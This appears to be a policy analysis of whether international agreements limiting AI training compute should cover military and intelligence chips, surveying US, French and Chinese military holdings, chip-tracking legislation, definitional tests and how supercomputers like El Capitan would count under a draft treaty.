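The US Congress is considering a limited version of on-chip monitoring for a different purpose, to stop the smuggling of American chips to China. Eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips, to show whether they have been diverted to a prohibited country.

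The mechanism could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits" under the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents audits as an option for computers that are not online. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that owners could hide diverted chips before an audit unless the audit was a surprise. The department would have a year to impose the first requirement. Rehman estimates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill became law.

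Chipmakers and their critics disagree about whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

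On November 30, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports where each GPU is. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect some chips in person after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to about half a percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. Nvidia has not given a date for the requirement, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and only its two newest generations of chips, which do not include the H100, can confirm their identity cryptographically.

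Customers install and control Nvidia's monitoring software, and it cannot switch a chip off, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* when the software was still optional. The software may be enough to find smuggled chips at companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, but a government that wanted to hide a cluster could choose not to install it.

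The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved attaching it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. He was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but both chambers still had to vote on the final package. The act would apply to American chips abroad. It would not require monitoring of chips inside the United States or of processors China makes for itself, nor would it check what any chip computes.

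Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the license before the chip could connect. This would come closer to the remote shutdown that the MIRI draft lists among its on-chip features. Under the draft, though, the United States and China would share the power to disable chips through the agreement's executive council. If the United States alone issued the licenses, it could shut down other countries' data centers, and China would have little reason to accept such chips as a way of verifying a treaty.

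## The argument for covering chips whoever owns them

Chip-tracking laws and Nvidia's software deal mostly with companies and smugglers. An international rule would also have to deal with defense ministries and intelligence agencies, which have strong reasons to keep outsiders away from their computers and more power to refuse than any company. Several proposals contain parts of an argument for covering their chips anyway. Put together, it has four premises:

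1. What a cluster can train depends on its size, whoever owns it.
2. Chips and models can pass between civilian and military hands.
3. An exempt stock above a modest size is enough to break a training limit.
4. Rivals will assume that a state is using its exemption.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, a state could defeat the agreement with its exempt chips. If premise 4 is also true, the agreement could fail even if no state used its chips this way. The conclusion is that the rule must cover military chips. This requires some way to check them, but not necessarily by sending foreign inspectors into classified buildings.

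### What a military cluster could train

How long a training run takes depends on the total computation and the speed of the cluster, not on who owns the chips. A thousand H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP as quickly on an air base as in a bank's data center.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would also presume that any unauthorized AI development above the training limits aims at superintelligence, so a state could not defend a larger run by showing that a ministry wanted a better logistics planner.

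Military computers could be used to train AI in secret, despite the objection that many run on isolated networks and do other work. Isolation would slow a secret project, because its engineers would need security clearances and could not download new software or borrow outside chips whenever they liked. But training does not need an internet connection once the data is inside. Ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), at about four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, which one person could carry in on a few hard drives. Isolation would also help hide the project. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on a rival's projects inside military facilities, and they propose protecting whistleblowers partly for this reason.

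The point about other work is stronger. Scher and colleagues accept that an intelligence agency's data center may exceed 16 H100-equivalents and have nothing to do with AI. A machine with slow connections between its processors could also train AI models far more slowly than its rated speed suggests. These are good reasons to monitor some machines lightly, but weaker reasons to leave them off the register, because other states would rely on its list of chips and connections to see that a machine is poorly suited to training.

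### Movement between civilian and military hands

An H100 can do the same computations whether a company or an army owns it. If military chips were exempt from the MIRI draft's controls on transfers, a government could buy or requisition chips from a registered data center and legally remove them from monitoring.

Models are even easier to move. One with 640 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.28 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A military laboratory could train a model above the limit and give it to a company, which could run it on monitored chips as though it were an old one, unless inspectors could tell the difference.

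*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a monitoring system, assumes that in the worst case the inspected side is a government and all its domestic companies working together as one party.

Armed forces today mostly buy their AI models from companies, so exempting them might seem to matter little. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the MIRI draft, Scher (2025) notes that large private companies do most AI development, which gives this view some support.

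An agreement that barred companies from training above 10^24 FLOP but exempted the military would make the military the only lawful place in the country to do such training. Researchers, contractors and funders would have a reason to move there. Scher worries that the United States and China might each divert some chips before monitoring began and recruit top scientists for a secret project. A military exemption would let both countries keep chips unmonitored and recruit those scientists openly.

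A ministry that buys models may still do some training. Adapting a purchased model to classified documents counts as post-training, which the MIRI draft bans above 10^23 FLOP. A ministry that only runs purchased models would lose little from a training limit, since the draft lets people keep running existing models. It would still lose some secrecy when others checked its chips, and a defense ministry is likely to care about that loss.

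### How large an exemption would be too large

An agreement could cover nearly all the world's chips and still leave out enough to break the limit. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Covering 99 percent of them would leave out about 200,000, and covering 99.9 percent would leave out about 20,000. If those 20,000 were as fast as H100s, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours.

Not every agreement needs such a strict standard. *A system overview* aims for monitoring under which evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. It leaves open how much evasion would matter, including whether defeating a slowdown would take several covert training runs and how large they would have to be. An agreement meant only to give warning of very large projects could perhaps ignore a few thousand unmonitored chips.

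An agreement can leave some chips uncovered if other states know how many there are. A general military exemption has no upper limit, so a state could keep adding chips to it. Negotiators could cap the exemption at, say, 5,000 chips, but other states would then need to know how many the military had. Even a capped exemption would therefore require some form of declaration.

Several small exempt sites might also be used together to train a large model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many data centers with little loss of efficiency. Verification would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones. If that assumption is right, exempting small military sites could be as dangerous as exempting a single large one. Otherwise, negotiators could safely exempt scattered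 small clusters for longer.

### What rivals would assume

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They were writing about chips that states fail to declare, but an exemption for military chips would give each side more reason for suspicion.

*A system overview* borrows a rule from cryptography, under which a state that wants to stay undetected will not cheat if its chance of getting caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds its expected gain. If it would lose ten times what it stood to gain, inspectors would need only a little more than a 10 percent chance of catching it. Inspectors never enter an exempt site, so their chance of catching anything there is zero, and a larger penalty would not help. Intelligence agencies might still learn something, but without help from inspections.

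Covering every cluster would make the discovery of hidden chips easier to interpret, though states could still hide chips and suspicion would remain. If the agreement has no military exemption, an undeclared cluster above the size threshold is a violation, whatever it is computing. With an exemption, the owner can reply that the cluster belongs to the army, and the accuser has to prove what the chips were doing. States can also be wrong about each other, which makes it dangerous to act on ambiguous evidence. The draft system's example is the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

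How much this premise matters depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. Scher argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill everyone, including its builders. Leaders who fully accepted this would have little wish to use a military exemption and less reason to suspect others of using theirs. Leaders who expected the winner of a race to gain a lasting advantage would have strong reasons to use the exemption and to suspect others of doing the same. Military coverage therefore matters most when the parties do not share the belief that motivates the MIRI draft.

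The hardest objection to answer is that insisting on military coverage may prevent any agreement. Scher and colleagues expect militarily powerful states to join only if doing so serves their security interests, and they acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. Nuclear test limits are a precedent for accepting a gap and narrowing it later. The 1963 ban left out underground tests, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those at 150 kilotons.

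Harack and colleagues suggest separating data centers from weapons as a partial reply. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-center computing but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. An agreement could therefore cover military data centers and exclude the software in missiles and drones. This would remove the least verifiable demand, but it would not persuade a ministry that objects to any outside check on its data centers. No government has negotiated an agreement that covers weapons software or one that excludes it, so there is no direct evidence of which the United States or China would accept.

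An agreement that exempts some chips also has drawbacks. Harack and colleagues argue that states often will not bind themselves unless others are bound too, and that an agreement is unlikely to change much if nobody can detect cheating. A government that believed its rival was training models on exempt chips might do the same, while its own companies continued to obey the limit.

### What the proposals provide for military chips

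The MIRI draft makes no exception based on who owns the chips, but it lets the technical body exempt particular activities. The examples are safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not defense. The body's head could exempt other activities judged safe, but the United States or China could veto the decision. Scher and colleagues worry that some states might see the less intrusive checks at sensitive sites as unfair.

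Scher and colleagues are less clear about the steps that might lead to the full agreement. In one possible early stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their "high-consequence AI systems". These would cover each system's purpose and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centers. The two governments would also give notice of major training runs. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether any of this includes military systems, so each government could interpret the requirements as narrowly as it liked. Scher's talk also covered chips that governments might hide, but did not separately discuss those their armed forces already hold.

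Another draft treaty would cap training computation worldwide, for both civilian and military development. States would report their own large concentrations of advanced hardware. The draft leaves the rules for outside investigations to later negotiation, so it covers militaries but does not yet establish how anyone would check their compliance.

Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that future agreements might have to govern even those uses. They don't propose a specific treaty, but they look for verification methods compatible with secrecy. They recommend that governments avoid placing AI data centers beside other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing that equipment. They also want research into data centers built in shipping containers, which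 inspectors could verify and a military could then move to an undisclosed location.

*A system overview* leaves the political choice open. It argues that its example rules, such as a duty to report AI systems during and after training, may already need verification that can withstand deliberate cheating, "especially if there are no exemptions for military AI systems".

### How the goal changes the answer

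The maximum number of chips an agreement can exempt depends on how much training it forbids and how long a violation should take. Dividing the training limit by that time in seconds, and then by 10^15 operations per second for each chip, gives the number in H100-equivalents.

The table compares MIRI's threshold of 16 with the results for two looser goals, a cap and a notice agreement. Both results treat a state's exempt chips as a single cluster. The cap uses the 10^27 FLOP limit found in two other proposals. The notice agreement covers runs as large as the biggest known when the MIRI draft appeared. Its calculation assumes that a rival wants six months to respond, which is also Scher and colleagues' estimate of the American lead.

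| Goal | Training limit or reporting threshold | Time a hidden run should take | Largest tolerable exempt stock, in H100-equivalents | After three years of threefold yearly algorithmic gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete halt | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 16 | 0.6 |
| Cap on training size | 10^27 FLOP | 2 years | 16,000 | 600 |
| Notice of large runs | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 months | 32,000 | 1,200 |

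Under a complete halt, premise 3 is true of almost any military cluster, so the case for including all of them is strong. The case is weaker under a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Negotiators could start with the largest military data centers and add a ministry's smaller machines later, though they would have only a few years to do so if algorithms kept improving at their previous rate.

A notice agreement can tolerate more unmonitored chips than other kinds of agreement, but exempting militaries would still weaken it. It is meant to protect each side from surprise, and the surprise a government is likely to fear most is a rival's secret military project. If each side reported its companies' training runs but not its military's, the warnings would cover the projects that were easiest to learn about anyway. A notice agreement could therefore ignore small clusters, whoever owns them, but it would need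 to include large military runs. It could ask for less information about those runs, such as a date and an approximate size, and not require an inspection of the work.

Covering military chips matters least for rules about releasing models to the public. Baker and colleagues give the example of a duty to test powerful models before wide release, which would rarely apply to a defense ministry that kept its models to itself. Such an agreement could exempt all military chips and still achieve most of its purpose, as long as companies could not avoid the tests by releasing models the military had trained.

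## What defense ministries and intelligence agencies hold

The more chips militaries have, the more a military exemption would leave uncovered. No defense ministry or intelligence agency is known to have published a full count. The public evidence comes from budget requests, press releases and purchase notices, mostly from the United States, France and China.

Governments can get AI computing for military and intelligence work in four ways:

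- Buy chips and run them.
- Pay a contractor to run chips for them.
- Rent capacity that a cloud company reserves for secret work.
- Take over civilian data centers in an emergency.

Nearly all the published numbers concern chips that armed forces buy for themselves, which may be a small part of what they can use.

### American clusters, present and planned

The clearest American figure is for a single rack. In July 2026, Nvidia donated a DGX GB300 system with 72 GPUs to the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, according to *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military’s top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026). The system was the first of its kind in the US military, and the school plans to use it for teaching and research, including weather prediction.

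Stanciuc also calls the rack the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer. That is hard to reconcile with Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, which describes American military computing centers with enormous total capacity. The claim might be true of a narrower category, such as single machines built for AI.

The Pentagon wants to own far more AI chips. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal initiative", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for government-owned data centers at several sites, certified to handle intelligence secrets, and for their first GPUs. Budget documents describe the Pentagon's current GPUs as "scattered clusters", so the plan would partly consolidate them for the Pentagon's own reasons. Inspectors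 would have fewer buildings to visit, but all of them would handle classified information.

As a rough guess, half of $29.5 billion would buy about 470,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. The true number could be several times lower, because newer chips are more expensive and more powerful, and construction might take a larger share of the money.

The Pentagon might not get the money. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes a multi-year request of $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal". The $29.5 billion is probably the first part of that request. The administration put the $46 billion in a separate package that the Senate could pass by simple majority. House appropriators called this way of funding defense "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense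 Funding*.

### Asgard and France's classified computing

France's main classified AI cluster is at Mont-Valérien, a military site just outside Paris. In October 2024, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that it had chosen Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecom company Orange to install it, with delivery expected in autumn 2025 and full operation by the end of that year. The ministry launched the supercomputer, named Asgard, in September 2025 and runs it with its defense AI agency, AMIAD, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025).

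Neither the ministry's announcement nor the coverage of the launch gives a chip count. Army Recognition says the design suits training runs that last several weeks on a network with no outside connection. About 550 H100-equivalents could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three weeks. Judging by its purpose, the machine, which the ministry presents as Europe's most powerful classified AI system, probably has more than that.

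A second French center does classified computing, but a rule about AI chips might not cover it. The CEA, France's atomic energy commission, has run the center with defense partners since 2022. Its machine has 768 general-purpose processors and about 2 petaflops of computing power, and the CEA's description lists no AI chips.

### What Chinese purchase records show

Most of the public evidence concerns China, because units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertise many of their purchases. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarizes a study of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025. Over 540 of the records list a specific accelerator. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and its H100 appears in 58. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia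 made to comply with the export rules, appear in 70 and 17 records respectively.

These are counts of records, and a record can cover one chip or hundreds. The records also document suppliers' agreements to deliver, not the deliveries themselves, according to the New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Some bids by the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's Cyberspace Force, fell through, and the institute listed them again in another form, so one purchase could appear twice.

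The records also miss purchases. WireScreen found that units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic. A count of American chips would leave out any Huawei chips that units bought, and secret purchases may never appear in a public notice.

Where the notices do give a quantity, it is usually small:

- In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s, as McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found.
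- In August 2025, the PLA Air Force Medical University asked for eight H200s to train language models for medical AI and biosurveillance, according to Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*.
- In January 2024, a cyber unit in Beijing asked for four A100 servers that could run a password-cracking program, according to The New York Times.

The first two, sixteen H100s and eight H200s, would fall outside the MIRI draft's definition if the buyer had no other chips in the building. Sixteen H100s are at the limit but not above it. Eight H200s have half the permitted speed and 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just under the cap of 1,280. The definition might cover the four A100 servers. With eight chips each, they would have the speed of about ten H100s, but with the 80-gigabyte A100 they would have twice the permitted memory.

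The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, awarded by far the largest contract in WireScreen's data, about $55 million for a cluster of 474 nodes (separate servers). WireScreen's summary does not give the number of chips per node, but the price sets a rough ceiling. At the 2025 price of an H100, $55 million would buy about 1,760 chips if none of it went to networking, storage or the markup on smuggled hardware. That many H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

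The research organization C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had links to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS considers this an undercount because it counted only chips named in the available documents.

John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told The New York Times that the records proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that the requests fell far short of the 100,000 or more chips that advanced AI systems typically use, and that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs "with millions to spare". Rizzo's figure deserves some caution because Nvidia wants to sell in China. Both claims could be true, since the PLA could buy American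 chips in small lots and rely on Huawei for the rest. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, say they cannot judge the scale of use from their own documents.

China's Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare, reconnaissance and domestic surveillance, was the largest buyer among the service branches in WireScreen's data. Its purchases are the nearest thing to public evidence of what an intelligence service buys. No comparable records are public for American or European intelligence agencies.

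### Computing that companies run for the military

A government can own computers and have a contractor run them, as the US Department of Energy does at its nuclear weapons laboratories, whose supercomputers mostly do other work. It can also rent computing from a commercial provider, for example in a classified cloud region, which is a group of data centers that the provider runs for secret work, separate from its public network. Army Recognition describes the American approach as a mix of the military's own clusters and classified cloud services from several vendors.

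Some of that work depends on commercial models as well as commercial computers. In September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI workloads off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Officials also described early use of "military-tuned" frontier models. Such tuning could exceed the MIRI draft's limit on post-training, so inspectors would want to know which chips were used and who owned them.

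Chips in a classified cloud region leave few traces in military purchase records because the military buys a service, and the chips would appear in the cloud company's purchases. Some of the chips that Epoch AI traced to their owners could already be in classified regions, and outsiders could not tell which ones.

The PLA also rents computing power. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a framework contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time to Paratera, a commercial supplier. The chips stay in a civilian data center, and the military sends jobs to it. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the contract would buy 1.4 million chip-hours. On H100s, that is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit in MIRI's ban, and the customer would not need to own any chips. McFaul and Bresnick report that another PLA unit asked in July 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required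 the supplier to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 GPUs.

The US Army is trying a different arrangement, in which companies build data centers on its land. In March 2026, it chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for one on about 1,384 acres of Fort Bliss, Texas, and CyrusOne for one on about 1,201 acres of Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the companies would pay for, build and operate these commercial centers, with first operations planned for fiscal years 2027 and 2029. The leases would run for 50 years. According to Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*, an Army spokesperson said the companies would pay in kind, which Task & Purpose describes as access to computing power. The parties had not yet agreed on final terms, which will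 determine how much computing the Army gets.

Other bases may also host AI data centers. In October 2025, the Air Force offered land at five bases for private AI data centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The land totals about 3,100 acres, with more than 2,100 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. The Army later opened nine more sites to bidders and would reject any proposal for a data center without its own power supply, according to Soha's Vietnamese-language report *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu*.

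### Civilian capacity a state could take over

Civilian chips may be the largest reserve of computing available to militaries. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China but does not separate military from civilian owners. If the Chinese government took over 1 percent of them and they were as fast as H100s, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a day. Individual civilian projects are already larger than anything in the PLA's published purchases. Reuters found a June 2025 tender for a computing hub in Xinjiang with more than 8,000 H200s, along with gaming cards and Huawei servers. The tender does not prove that the chips arrived.

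The US government can influence private AI without owning it. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most capable models, which briefly took them offline worldwide, according to Balents (2026) in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*. The government can also give a defense contract a DX rating, which moves it ahead of all the supplier's other orders. Cowan notes in *The Soldier’s Servant* that a commission advising Congress on China recommended in 2024 that a "Manhattan Project-like" program for artificial general intelligence should have this rating. The rating would speed up deliveries of new chips, but it would not by itself give the government a company's running cluster. For that, officials would need other legal powers and probably the help of the company's engineers.

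### How the known totals compare

The military purchases with published chip counts are tiny compared with the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The table shows these purchases alongside commercial holdings and the Pentagon's plans.

| Holding | Chips | Share of the world's frontier AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory's request, May 2025 | 16 | under 0.0001% |
| Naval Postgraduate School rack | 72 | 0.0004% |
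| Chinese military university's cluster, rough ceiling from its price | about 1,760 | 0.009% |
| Planned civilian hub in Xinjiang, H200s only | over 8,000 | 0.04% |
| One large commercial AI cluster, by Nvidia's description | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Pentagon's plan, if half the money bought H100s at 2025 prices | about 470,000 | 2% |
| All chips attributed to China | 1.12 million | 5.5% |

The published purchases give only a minimum for military holdings, probably far below the true total, since they omit the chips in Asgard and in the classified cloud. They don't give a maximum, because hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner and some could belong to a ministry. A strict agreement would have to cover even the known holdings, since the 72 chips in Monterey are more than four times the MIRI limit. A notice agreement that tolerates 32,000 unmonitored chips could leave out every military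 cluster with a published size, though that would change within a few years if Congress funded the Pentagon's plan.

### Speculation about Beijing Military City

Some analysts suspect that much larger military clusters exist in secret. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a command complex in southwest Beijing could hide a data center for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Webster cites Financial Times reporting that the site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues that a command center provides a cover for the heavy security, that a nearby lake could supply cooling and mask some of the heat, and that training works best on one large campus.

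All of this describes what the site would allow. Webster reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, based on a preliminary review by a non-specialist, and adds that a government running such a program would try to hide it. That is true, but a site without such a program would also show no evidence, so the lack of evidence cannot support the theory.

The size of the site is also weak evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need a building of about 2,000 square meters, or half an acre. A hundred thousand would need about five acres, which many ordinary industrial sites could provide. Electricity is harder to obtain, since a cluster of that size would draw about 100 megawatts day and night. Evidence for Webster's theory would include a power supply far beyond what a command center needs, a large cooling plant, deliveries of servers, or AI engineers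 being hired to work there. No such evidence is public. A secret program might not need a single campus either, if Harack and colleagues are right to plan for training spread over many sites.

### Why ownership is a poor test

An agreement that exempted "military-held" chips would have to define the term. Defining it by ownership, the obvious test, would give odd results for each kind of holding.

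| Kind of holding | Example | Owner of the chips | Result if military-owned chips are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the military runs | Naval Postgraduate School rack | The school, or the foundation that received the gift | Possibly exempt, though it does weather research |
| Chips a contractor runs | Nuclear weapons laboratories | US Department of Energy | Covered, because the department is not a defense ministry |
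| Cloud capacity reserved for secret work | Pentagon's classified cloud | Cloud companies | Covered, though it handles military secrets |
| Civilian capacity | Planned Xinjiang hub | A company | Covered until the state buys it |

A similar reversal occurs with Chinese universities. The Air Force Medical University's chips for medical AI would be exempt because the university belongs to the PLA, while chips at Beihang University, which is not part of the PLA but has a history of defense research, would be covered. In December 2025, Beihang's cybersecurity school was looking to rent H200-level computing power.

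Asgard adds another problem because the French ministry intends it for companies as well as the armed forces. If the ministry's chips were exempt, a private firm could train a model there that it could not legally train in its own data center. A government could also buy a commercial cluster and lease it back to the seller, which would exempt the chips without moving them.

Other tests have different faults. A test of location would exempt a commercial data center on the Army base at Fort Bliss, even if most of its customers were ordinary businesses. A test of use would exempt the classified cloud but not the weather research, which is closer to what negotiators would want. Balents similarly argues that a commercial data center stops being neutral once it contributes significantly to military activity. But use can change within hours, and other states could confirm it only through the monitoring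 that the exemption was supposed to avoid. A test of control would exempt any cluster the government could commandeer, which in some countries might be all of them.

The definition would matter even in the MIRI draft, which has no exemption based on ownership. The draft allows lighter physical inspection at military and intelligence sites, so a state would gain by labeling as many sites as possible this way. Negotiators could limit this by requiring states to declare every cluster by size and then name the rooms or racks that need special handling. Other governments could at least count those claims and object if they covered a large share of a country's chips.

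## Classified supercomputers that do other work

Some of the largest supercomputers that a state would label as sensitive are used mostly for work other than AI. Governments use supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons, break codes and forecast the weather. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would still cover these machines, because it counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster, whatever it was bought for.

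A weapons simulation divides an object into many small cells and applies the same equations to each one at every time step. GPUs are good at this kind of repetitive arithmetic, which AI training also uses. Many supercomputers therefore get most of their speed from chips that could train a language model.

### El Capitan in H100-equivalents

El Capitan is a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. It mainly runs the modeling that the US National Nuclear Security Administration uses to certify aging nuclear warheads, according to HotHardware's *AMD And HPE Unveil El Capitan, World’s Most Powerful Supercomputer*. Two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, share it.

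LLNL's *Reference Systems* puts El Capitan in the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility and lists 44,544 AMD MI300A processors with a combined peak of 2,792.9 petaflops, or about 2.8 × 10^18 operations per second. That figure is almost certainly for 64-bit numbers, because the same list rates a smaller machine, Matrix, at 3.8 petaflops for 112 H100s. That is 34 trillion operations per second per chip, whereas an H100 does 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

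The draft's conversion formula, speed times number length, then gives:

- 2,792,900 × 64 = about 178.7 million
- 178.7 million ÷ 15,824 = about 11,300 H100-equivalents

This is a minimum. The same method would count Matrix as only 15 H100-equivalents, just under the limit of 16, although it contains 112 H100s. An H100 is 29 times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones, but the formula assumes a factor of only four. The draft does not specify which number format to use when the results differ. Negotiators would need to require the one that gives the highest count, or supercomputers would look several times smaller than they are.

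An MI300A is about as fast as an H100 in half precision, so a more realistic figure for El Capitan is 44,500 H100 equivalents. Each processor has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*, so 11 of them would exceed the draft's memory limit. Because the processor combines ordinary computing cores and GPU units in one package with shared memory, the laboratory could not move the AI-capable hardware elsewhere and keep the rest.

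| Training run | At 11,300 H100-equivalents | At 44,500 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's reporting duty begins | 15 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins | 25 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known runs when the draft appeared | 17 months | 4 months |
| 10^27 FLOP, the cap in two other proposals | 2.8 years | 8.5 months |

The times assume that each H100-equivalent performs 10^15 operations per second and that the training run uses the whole machine. Real training would be slower, especially at first, because engineers would have to adapt their software to the machine.

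Supercomputers without GPUs are harder to classify. LLNL's Dane uses only general-purpose Intel processors and has a peak speed of 10.7 petaflops. Under the formula, it counts as about 43 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the limit. But the draft defines a covered cluster as a set of AI chips, and Dane has none in the usual sense, so it would count as a supercomputer but perhaps not as a cluster. At its peak speed, Dane would need about nine months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so leaving out machines like it would matter much less than leaving out El Capitan.

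### How simulation differs from training

Simulations usually use 64-bit numbers because a program may calculate millions of steps in sequence, and small rounding errors can grow until the answer is wrong. Training an AI model needs less precision because each step only has to move the model's parameters in approximately the right direction. Developers therefore train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and use less memory.

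Simulation and AI training also send data between chips along different routes, though both need fast links. In a typical simulation, each chip handles one region of space and, after every step, exchanges values at the region's edges with the chips handling neighboring regions. In the most common form of large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the same model, works on different data, and then combines its proposed changes to the model with those of the other groups across the whole cluster.

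Training creates a rhythm in a chip's power draw because it repeats the same cycle. The model processes some data, works backward to find how each parameter contributed to its errors, and then updates the parameters. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update was the easiest part to recognize in a chip's electricity use. They expect memory speed to limit the chip during the update, so it briefly draws less power. Training also keeps extra data in memory for these updates, while running a finished model does not. Some simulations can fill memory too, so a full memory alone is weak evidence of training.

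Job length distinguishes AI training from other work on small clusters. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years on 16 H100s, and hardly any other job lasts that long. On El Capitan, the same run would take six to 25 hours. Its operators could also save the model partway through and continue another day, so the run would look like several ordinary jobs.

Counting operations does not help much either. Glenn K. Lockwood's *El Capitan* reports that the benchmark run that put the machine first in the world rankings in November 2024 took 1.75 hours at 1.742 × 10^18 operations per second. That is about 1.1 × 10^22 operations on 64-bit numbers. The draft would count each as four 16-bit operations, which brings the total to about four times the level at which training runs need approval, even though the benchmark only solves a large set of equations and trains nothing.

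### Limits on precision

The MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict the numerical precision of chip operations to separate AI from other work. If El Capitan could use only 64-bit numbers, it could still run simulations that need them, but AI training would lose the speed that shorter numbers allow.

The restriction would slow training but not prevent it. The extra digits do little for a model, so a 64-bit operation is worth about one 16-bit operation in training, though the draft counts it as four. At its 64-bit peak, El Capitan could perform 10^24 such operations in about four days, compared with six hours in half precision, so the restriction would do little to stop runs of that size. Under the looser cap of 10^27, it would lengthen the shortest run that reaches the cap from 8.5 months to 11 years, which could be enough to stop one.

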